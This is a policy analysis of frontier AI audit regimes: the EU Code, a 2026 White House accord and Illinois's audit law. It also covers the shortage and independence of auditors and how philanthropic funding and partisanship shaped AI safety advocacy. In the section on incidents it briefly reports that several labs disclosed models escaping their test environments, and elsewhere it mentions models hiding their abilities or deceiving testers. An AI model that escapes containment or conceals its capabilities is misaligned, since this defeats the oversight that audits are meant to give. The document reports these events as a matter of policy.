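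This exception is the clearest sign in any of these measures that the drafters worried there might be too few evaluators. It also gives a lab little reason to want more of them, because a lab that finds no qualified evaluator doesn't have to be evaluated. To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the relevant risk, experience of testing models and good information security, and a lab that reads those conditions strictly may find that no one meets them.

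The Code also asks companies to give outside evaluators free access to their models (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). This helps small groups most, since running thousands of tests at list prices can be expensive. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, but Meta refused, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. During the drafting, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, had complained that external assessments were burdensome. It made a related argument against the audits in Illinois a year later.

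### The White House accord

The federal government has not required audits, but it has persuaded companies to promise them. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

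The accord describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" should assess the controls, and a committee of independent board members should receive everyone's reports and make sure problems are fixed.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

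In December, each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January, and will aim to hold the board committee's meeting by then. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

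The White House published the deadline on 3 December, which left the companies four weeks to hire an auditor. OpenAI and Anthropic already worked with evaluators. A company without one would find it easiest to extend a contract with a firm it already used, which for companies of this size will often be a large accounting or consulting firm. A short deadline can therefore favour large auditors even without a rule about size.

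The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" is also broad. An auditor who checks whether a lab kept its promises does a different job from an evaluator who spends six weeks testing a few models for deception, but either could qualify.

### Did prominent advocates make the difference?

The four state bills had similar supporters but different results.

| Bill | Prominent supporters | Prominent opponents | Result |
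|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Encode and two other advocacy groups; Hinton, Bengio | OpenAI, Google, Meta; Li, LeCun | passed with audits, then vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Encode and two other advocacy groups; Anthropic | technology trade groups | law without audits |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Encode; Hinton, Bengio | technology trade groups | law without audits |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Secure AI Project; Anthropic, OpenAI | NetChoice, Chamber of Progress, TechNet and others | law with audits from 2028 |

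Scientists' fame explains very little about whether governments adopt audits. Hinton and Bengio are among the best-known scientists, yet they supported one bill that the governor vetoed and another whose audit requirement was removed. In California, other famous scientists opposed them, so a legislator who wanted to defer to experts could choose which ones to follow.

The size of the advocacy groups doesn't explain the outcomes either. They were small in every case, including Illinois, where they won against opponents with much richer backers. WIRED lists Google, Apple, Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz among the partners of the Chamber of Progress. On the day of the Illinois House vote, the Chamber asked lawmakers to reject the bill, but no House member voted against it.

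The most obvious change in Illinois was that two leading labs wanted the bill to pass. Anthropic told WIRED that it was the first lab to support the bill. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, and in 2025 it asked California to accept other safety agreements, such as the EU's Code, instead of the state's own rules. By May 2026 its chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, was praising the Illinois legislature's "real bipartisan leadership". He had also told WIRED that OpenAI's AI policy now centred on passing a series of similar state laws. MultiState reports that OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", meaning that matching state laws would amount to a national standard without Congress.

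The labs' support probably helped a lot, since it is hard to argue that a law will cripple an industry when two of its leaders have endorsed it. But there are other possible explanations. Illinois has far fewer AI companies to offend than California, and AI models had become more alarming by 2026. The legislature could also copy two existing state laws, so the audit was the only major new part. And the labs may have supported the audit because it was modest. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which could have held developers liable for catastrophes, so its endorsement of an audit against its own published promises doesn't show that it would accept a stricter one.

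Dangerous incidents are another possible cause. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had AI models score how much outside scrutiny different technologies received over time. He concludes in *The Launch of AVERI* that scrutiny usually either jumps after an accident that kills many people or rises slowly over decades, though he warns readers not to take the details too seriously. The accord loosely fits the first pattern, since it came after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed models escaping their test environments, although nobody had died. Illinois doesn't fit, because its lawmakers voted two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

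Small groups still had an important role. They helped to write the bills, kept reviving the audit proposal after it failed and gave sympathetic legislators something to vote for. An organisation with a staff of three can apparently do this. Encode could not make the labs stop objecting, but it isn't obvious that a much larger staff would have helped.

### Are there too few auditors?

In Illinois, the trade groups mainly objected that the state was requiring a service that did not exist. According to NYU Stern's summary, they argued that there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards to audit against. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, told WIRED that companies would have to expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors". TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, warned that private companies would make highly subjective judgements without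 national standards.

The shortage of auditors affected how lawmakers wrote the audit requirement and when it begins, but they still adopted it. *Illinois Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill Requiring Audits of AI Companies* reports that amendments clarified the qualifications auditors would need, protected companies' confidential data and set out more precisely what an audit involves. Audits start a year after most of the law takes effect.

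Independent experts describe the same shortage as opponents, who have an obvious reason to call a law premature. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argued in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, because it can't audit work in which it has no expert. Krywko also reports that there is no standard for a rigorous audit. Kahn adds that few people have both the technical and governance knowledge, and that the labs often hire them away with lucrative offers.

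Since working on the report *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has moved to Anthropic and one adviser to OpenAI. Ziosi concludes that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

How bad the shortage is depends on what lawmakers mean by an audit. Suppose ten developers need one every year, and checking whether a developer followed its own framework takes ten people three months. That is 25 person-years of work annually, equal to METR's entire technical staff. It would strain the existing specialists, though a large accounting firm could easily supply that many people. If each audit instead needed 50 people all year, to come closer to matching the development team role by role, the total would be 500 person-years. Marius Hobbhahn's highest estimate for the whole AI safety field in 2023 was 500 full-time researchers. These staffing figures are guesses, but given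 the twentyfold difference between them, a legislature could reasonably require the smaller audit now and wait to require the larger one.

NYU Stern replies more generally to the trade groups that the law will itself create auditors, because firms will train people once they know that customers must buy the service. This is plausible, and an auditing profession may never form without guaranteed work. But the first audits may be poor. Brundage, who strongly favours more auditing, worries about auditors "churning out zillions of low-grade audits" to meet unrealistic deadlines. The accord's four-week deadline for hiring seems likely to encourage such audits.

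### AVERI

Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after seven years and co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which launched in January 2026. The think tank aims to make outside audits of frontier labs effective and universal. It plans to run some pilot audits but doesn't intend to become a large auditor. Brundage told Kahn that start-ups or existing accounting and testing firms could take on the work.

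AVERI published a plan for frontier AI auditing, written by Brundage and more than 30 researchers and governance experts. It defines four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest level, outsiders do some testing with limited access, much as they do for labs today. The highest level would give enough confidence to support an international treaty. The scale could reduce the confusion in the accord, since a company would have to state which level its auditor had reached.

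Brundage proposes mixed teams to address the shortage of people. A team might include staff from an accounting firm, security specialists who test computer systems by breaking into them, researchers from an AI safety non-profit and perhaps an academic. No single organisation would need every skill, so one with ten people could contribute to an audit it could not do alone.

AVERI also hopes to create demand for audits without new laws. Insurers could require an audit before covering a business that relies on AI, investors could ask for one before buying shares in a lab, and large customers could make one a condition of a contract. One specialist insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, has donated to AVERI.

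AVERI is another small organisation with a lot of influence for its size. Brundage's launch announcement named six colleagues. AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million. The full $13 million would pay for 14 staff for two years, or about $460,000 per person per year. At that rate, the Illinois audit imagined above would cost each developer about $1.2 million, slightly more than the largest fine for skipping it once.

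Brundage's years at OpenAI probably brought AVERI more attention than its budget did, but they also give sceptics a reason to ask about its ties to AI labs. AVERI accepts donations from current and former lab employees below executive level, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have offered it free use of their models. No single donor provides most of its money.

### Licensing auditors

Neither mixed teams nor assurance levels would stop a company from choosing the most lenient auditor available. Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, raised this problem with the accord in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), asking who audits the AI auditors. In 1933, when Congress was considering whether to require independent audits of companies that sold shares to the public, a senator asked Arthur Carter, who led New York's society of accountants, who audited the accountants.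 "Our conscience," Carter replied. Congress gave accountants the work anyway. Almost 70 years later, the Enron scandal led it to set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies.

Brundage wants a similar body for AI. It would pay more than the government does so that it could hire experts, but it would still have public powers to fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. MATS's *Patricia Paskov & Miles Brundage (AVERI)*, a notice for a research training programme, lists designing such a body among its possible projects.

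California legislators proposed two other ways to do this in 2025. Under Jerry McNerney's SB 813, the state would license private organisations to certify AI models, and developers who earned a certificate would gain some protection in lawsuits. Fathom, a non-profit that also funds AVERI, promoted the idea. The legal protection would give companies a reason to volunteer, but certifiers would have to compete for their business, and asking fewer questions might be the easiest way to win it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's simpler bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to register with the state and let people report their misconduct. Neither bill had become law by the end of 2025.

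A 2024 bill by US Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito would have directed NIST to write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators. Common guidelines might help small groups more than a licensing requirement would, because the groups could follow published methods without paying for a licence.

### The accounting firms

Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project told WIRED that people broadly expect labs to use the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) for the Illinois audits. Each of these firms has hundreds of thousands of staff. Wisor thought labs might also choose members of the AI Evaluator Forum, such as METR and Transluce.

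Accounting firms are already preparing. PwC's British business launched a service called Assurance for AI in June 2025. EY's assurance practice published advice for company boards, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), within six weeks of the signing.

These firms know how to check whether an organisation follows its own procedures, which is most of what Illinois asks for. They have much less experience judging whether a model is hiding its abilities. Like Accenture, they are large enough to do the audits, but their size also makes them valuable customers of the labs they would audit. PwC became OpenAI's largest business customer and first reseller in 2024, and Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would give more than 470,000 employees access to Claude.

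### How the rules could favour large or small auditors

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets no minimum size for an auditor, but its wording may favour big firms. It requires auditors to have "experience employing or contracting with individuals" who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm can meet this requirement by hiring a few specialists as contractors, while a new group of excellent researchers might struggle to show such experience as an organisation.

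The law also requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which is what American accountants have called their profession's rules for decades. Courts or state officials may interpret the phrase more broadly for AI, but until they do, a cautious company will feel safer hiring an accountant.

The rule on conflicts of interest could have the opposite effect. A lab may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it may not make payment depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest". If the term covers only shares and loans, a firm that resells a lab's products could probably still audit that lab. A broader definition might exclude the firm, but it could also exclude METR, which receives large amounts of free computing credit.

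The EU's Digital Services Act, which Cooley cites as a similar audit regime, is more precise. Very large online platforms must have annual audits by an auditor that has not sold them other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. This protects specialists that only do audits, but accounting firms still did much of the first round. EY audited Google and Meta, and KPMG audited TikTok, while Wikipedia used Holistic AI, a much smaller specialist. Large firms can evidently comply with a strict rule by giving up some consulting work.

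Limits on how much of its income an auditor may earn from one client could exclude specialist AI auditors. The international ethics code for accountants requires extra safeguards when a listed client provides more than 15 per cent of a firm's fees, and eventually requires the firm to give up the audit. An AI auditor that worked only for labs would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15 per cent, and there are only a handful of frontier labs. The Big Four accounting firms would stay far below the limit. Legislators who copied this rule to protect independence would exclude nearly every specialist unless they counted donations and government grants as income.

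Licences have a similar effect because much of their cost is fixed. If accreditation, insurance and secure offices cost $1 million a year, which is a guess, they would take up about 12 per cent of METR's 2025 budget but less than 0.002 per cent of Accenture's annual revenue.

Lawmakers who want to keep small auditors in the market could license teams instead of requiring every member to qualify separately. They could also let different organisations audit different risks, so that a group of biologists would check only a lab's safeguards against biological weapons. They could require labs to provide secure rooms and computers on their own premises, an arrangement Illinois already lets labs insist on for confidentiality. That would spare small groups one of their largest fixed costs, though it would leave the lab in control of where its auditors work.

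## Philanthropic funding in Washington and the charge of bias

Much of the early work on AI risk policy in Washington depended on one funder, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. From 2023, journalists, senators and eventually White House officials accused the organisations it supported of bias. Those organisations included RAND, which is among the oldest and largest American think tanks, so the dispute tests whether age and size protect an organisation's credibility.

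### Where the money went

The largest early recipient was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Open Philanthropy provided almost all of CSET's funding. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, later worked in the Biden White House and became RAND's chief executive in 2022.

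RAND dates from 1948 and has nearly 2,000 staff, more than 50 times as many as METR. It gets most of its income from the US government. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* describes gifts that Matheny could spend at his discretion. He used them for a policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a China research centre and a research fund. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, from the couple's foundation, explains that Matheny's earlier work on technology and security had impressed Open Philanthropy.

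The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical backgrounds and helps them find one- or two-year placements in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* The information below about its grants comes from the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

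| Recipient | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | 2019–2021 | $97 million |
| Horizon | at its founding | $2.9 million |
| Horizon | 2023 | $11.8 million |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million |
| RAND | 2024 | $2.5 million and $5 million |
| RAND | after July 2024 | $6 million |
| RAND | May 2025 | $2.5 million |

The gifts to RAND total $32 million. Even in 2023, they were well under a tenth of its revenue, so RAND could have survived without them. But its new AI work depended on them much more than RAND as a whole did.

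### Politico's reports and the replies

Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows across Washington. In Fortune's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) listed some of the offices where they worked. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer was relying on three senators to lead on AI legislation, and each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

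In December Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts for President Biden's executive order on AI. They had worked mainly on the section requiring developers of powerful models to share safety test results with the government. A RAND spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions and that the host offices direct the fellows' work. Ben Buchanan, who moved from CSET to the Biden White House, said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior staff. He added that the White House had hired him under a law that President Trump had also used.

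The accusations later came from inside the government. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was hurting start-ups. Regulatory capture means companies bend rules to their own advantage. Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported exempting smaller firms from California's SB 53. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) made a similar charge against organisations that warn the public about AI.

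Critics tended to combine three charges, each of which could be true without the others: that the funder hid its influence, that the people it paid shared an ideology, and that their advice made money for AI companies.

### Hidden influence

The placements were easy to miss. They relied on the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets non-profits and universities lend staff to the government. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, began investigating them in 2024. He pointed out that agencies don't have to report such assignments to the government's personnel office, according to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*.

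Open Philanthropy published its grants and Horizon listed its fellows. In a September 2024 letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) released, Cruz cited both organisations' websites as evidence against them. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers paid for it.

The charge is stronger for RAND's drafting, because the public learned its extent from a journalist. Even so, Cruz noted that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made in testimony to Congress a month earlier. RAND's advice was therefore public, but few people knew how directly RAND was helping to turn it into policy.

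### Shared ideology

This charge has the best evidence. Horizon's co-founder and one of its senior directors had worked at CSET, and Matheny had sat on Horizon's advisory board. Many of the people involved came from effective altruism or had links to it. In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, Leicht, a policy analyst sympathetic to AI safety, argues that a few funders with the same idea of a good organisation decided which groups would exist, so the groups came to hold similar views on policy and rarely disagreed in public.

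In December 2023, three Republicans and three Democrats from the House science committee raised a related concern about the research itself in a letter to NIST, which was setting up the American AI safety institute (House Science Committee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023). They complained that AI safety researchers often cited one another and that their findings had not faced enough criticism from other experts. The press reported that NIST had been planning to fund work at RAND.

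But a person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows held a wide range of views, and some fellows have published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken fellows. These placements make party bias less likely, but they don't rule out a shared belief that AI is very dangerous, which people in either party can hold. That belief may be true, but agreement among ten groups with the same funder and similar staff is much weaker evidence for it than agreement among ten independent groups would be.

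### Commercial interest

Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, and his stake was reportedly worth about $500 million by 2025. While RAND was working on the executive order, Matheny was one of the trustees who help oversee Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, called it a conflict of interest for Horizon's fellows to work on policies in which their funder had a stake.

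It is hard to argue that the whole network existed to benefit Anthropic, because Open Philanthropy began funding CSET in 2019, two years before Anthropic first raised money. In 2017 it had donated $30 million to OpenAI, which brought it a board seat but no shares. Cruz called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of the AI companies, but most of its money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna, not the companies. He also described Matheny as a current Anthropic trustee, but Matheny had stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Matheny did have a conflict of interest when RAND helped with the order, but it had ended by the time Cruz wrote.

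Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake to charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. This answers the accusation that he would profit personally, but it removes only part of his interest in the company's success, because his philanthropy may still have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

Critics have also disagreed about how the companies would benefit. Politico's sources in 2023 feared that talk of distant catastrophes would distract Congress from regulating technology companies now. Sacks and Cruz argued that the safety groups wanted too much regulation, which only large companies could afford. Either criticism could be right about a particular policy. A licence for every AI developer would probably help companies that already had lawyers and safety teams. A law like the one in Illinois, which covers only developers with revenue above $500 million, mostly burdens the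 large companies that have been accused of wanting regulation.

Export controls are a harder case. Buchanan helped to design the Biden administration's limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Anthropic later urged Trump to keep them. The controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the company has a commercial reason to support them. But many national security conservatives also want them, for reasons unrelated to Anthropic's profits. A policy that suits a donor's investment is not enough to prove bias, because the same belief about AI may have led the donor to both.

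### What officials did next

Officials kept using the network's people and ideas after Politico's reports. Biden signed his executive order two weeks after the first report. Republican senator Jim Banks later had a Horizon fellow in his office while his staff were working with Democrat Elizabeth Warren's on letters about chip sales to China. In 2025 he introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips, though his office did not tell the Washington Examiner whether the fellow had worked on it. According to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, every fellow who had finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge recommends Horizon to donors, so it has a reason to present the record favourably, but a discredited programme would probably have had more trouble finding its fellows permanent jobs.

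Jay Obernolte, one of the Republicans who signed the letter to NIST, also supported some AI safety measures. In 2026 he and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would turn the strictest state rules on frontier AI into federal law and give more money to CAISI, the renamed American institute. In exchange, it would override many state laws.

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025, but he revoked dozens of Biden's orders that day, so the revocation is weak evidence about RAND. The change of president affected the policy far more than the previous 15 months of criticism had.

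In September 2026 the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) and *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describe how officials cast the movement as an enemy. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the defence department's slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". The movement was an easy political target. A 2024 survey cited by Forlini found that about 70 per cent of its members lean left, and Moskovitz had pledged $20 million in 2016 to help defeat Trump.

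Public worry about AI grew anyway. A Politico poll found that 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. People may have been reacting more to that summer's incidents than to anything an advocacy group wrote, so the poll isn't evidence that the groups kept their credibility. Two weeks after the slogan appeared, Trump signed the accord in which AI companies promised to let independent outsiders assess their controls, which safety groups had wanted for years. An administration can apparently adopt an idea while disparaging the people who promoted it.

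### RAND compared with smaller groups

RAND's standing did not protect it from criticism and may even have attracted some, because a think tank known for neutral advice to the Pentagon makes a better story than an unknown charity with the same donor. But RAND had government contracts, lawyers and decades of other work to fall back on. Open Philanthropy also kept funding it. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records $2.5 million given in May 2025.

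Cruz also targeted a much smaller British non-profit, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In November 2024 he asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign organisations had broken the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people doing political work for foreign interests to register. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) mentions GovAI's lobbying and a conference it had co-hosted in San Francisco. GovAI told FedScoop that it was strictly independent and would cooperate. No public case against it is known to have followed. GovAI's nationality seems to have hurt it more than its size, since Cruz could not have called RAND foreign.

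The subpoenas OpenAI sent in 2025 show more clearly how an organisation's size matters when it is under attack. Elon Musk had sued to stop OpenAI from restructuring as a more conventional company. As part of its defence, OpenAI demanded documents from at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. One was Encode, the three-person group that co-sponsored SB 53. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy had served him the papers at home during dinner in August, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about the bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had supported Musk in court and that OpenAI wanted to know who was behind the group. Encode said Musk did not fund it.

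Tyler Johnston, who runs a tiny watchdog called The Midas Project, said a subpoena from OpenAI had asked for a list of every journalist and congressional office his group had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring. He also said insurers had refused to cover the group because of the dispute. Answering such a subpoena might cost $100,000 in legal fees, though that figure is a guess. RAND could easily absorb that expense, but for a three-person group it might equal a year's salary for one employee.

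There is little sign that the subpoenas reduced the groups' credibility. Newsom signed SB 53 weeks after Encode received its subpoena. When Calvin made the story public in October, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote that "this doesn't seem great". A large company that sends a deputy to serve a subpoena on a small critic risks looking as if it has something to hide. Small groups seem more vulnerable than RAND to losing money and time, but not obviously to losing credibility.

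These comparisons are loose, because RAND faced questions from a senator, GovAI faced a request to prosecutors, and Encode faced a company's lawyers. Nobody has measured how much officials trusted any of the three before and after these events.

### Election spending

By 2026 both sides of the debate over AI regulation were spending on elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict AI rules, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, a network founded by two former members of Congress, one from each party, supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026.

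The two networks fought each other in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, the state legislator behind the RAISE Act, was running. Leicht writes in *The Flood* that $19 million of spending for Bores was not enough. The fight made Bores better known, but Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start, won.

Leicht expects far more money soon, because employees of the AI labs will become rich when their companies go public. He worries that it will all go to the few safety organisations that can already handle large political donations. Opponents can easily identify a small cluster, raise money against it and cancel out its spending at a fraction of the cost. If AI money turns every race into a fight about AI, politicians may avoid the subject. He wants many organisations with different politics, so that a security-minded Republican and a left-wing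 populist could each find a safety group they trust.

Leicht also thinks the leading groups have committed themselves to one strategy. When Trahan and Obernolte released their draft, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan because the bill would override state laws. Leicht admits that he liked the bill, but he worries that other politicians who want to try a new compromise on safety will expect the same treatment.

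A group's risk of reputational damage depends on how closely the public links it to other groups. Suppose there are ten groups, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of a scandal in a given year. If the public treats them as separate, each group's chance of being hurt by a scandal stays at 5 per cent, but it rises to about 40 per cent if the public treats them as one movement, because a scandal at any of them then hurts them all. Splitting a big organisation into small ones therefore protects their reputations only if outsiders can tell them apart, which is difficult when they share a funder.

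The strongest objection, which Leicht takes seriously, is that a divided movement may never win anything. A single well-funded strategy might pass a law, while ten small groups argue about what it should contain. Leading the Future also formed before Public First, which somewhat weakens his account of the backlash, since industry money might have arrived however the safety groups had organised themselves.

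Having more organisations would not resolve concerns about who funds them. If lab employees funded them all with Anthropic or OpenAI shares, critics could still accuse them of commercial bias, even if the groups disagreed on everything else. METR avoids this by refusing donations from employees of frontier labs. Few political groups are likely to do the same when so much money is on offer.

### How AI policy becomes partisan

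Jacobson and colleagues studied why politicians split along party lines over AI. They surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022 and traced how three states had passed AI laws. They identify four possible triggers: how people define the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which older political issue AI becomes linked to.

In 2019 an Idaho bill would have required proof that software used to assess defendants before trial was free of bias. Some legislators disputed that such systems were racially biased, so the sponsor dropped the requirement but kept a rule that the public could inspect how the software worked. The legislature passed the amended bill unanimously. In Colorado, insurance associations and civil rights and consumer groups were on opposite sides of a 2021 bill on insurers' use of AI. No academics testified, and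 the vote followed party lines. A year later six academics supported a Colorado bill to limit facial recognition, and more Republicans voted for it than for the insurance bill. The academics may have helped, but the second bill restricted schools and the police rather than private businesses, and far fewer companies opposed it.

Republicans in the survey gave much more weight than Democrats to listening to private companies, but when asked about specific ethical or security issues, the two parties ranked "academic researchers and think tanks" about equally. The second result is encouraging for groups with technical findings, although the category is too broad to show whether legislators would distinguish a university from RAND, or RAND from a new non-profit. The survey could also have missed a moderate difference between the parties, because only about 2 per cent of invited legislators took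 part, including roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans.

Sixty-seven per cent of Democrats preferred formal regulation to looser oversight, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that early agreement on mild measures, such as telling job applicants that AI will assess them, hid this disagreement and would weaken once legislators proposed stronger rules. Yet in 2026 the Illinois House voted unanimously to require audits of frontier labs, in the same year that the federal government was denouncing effective altruists.
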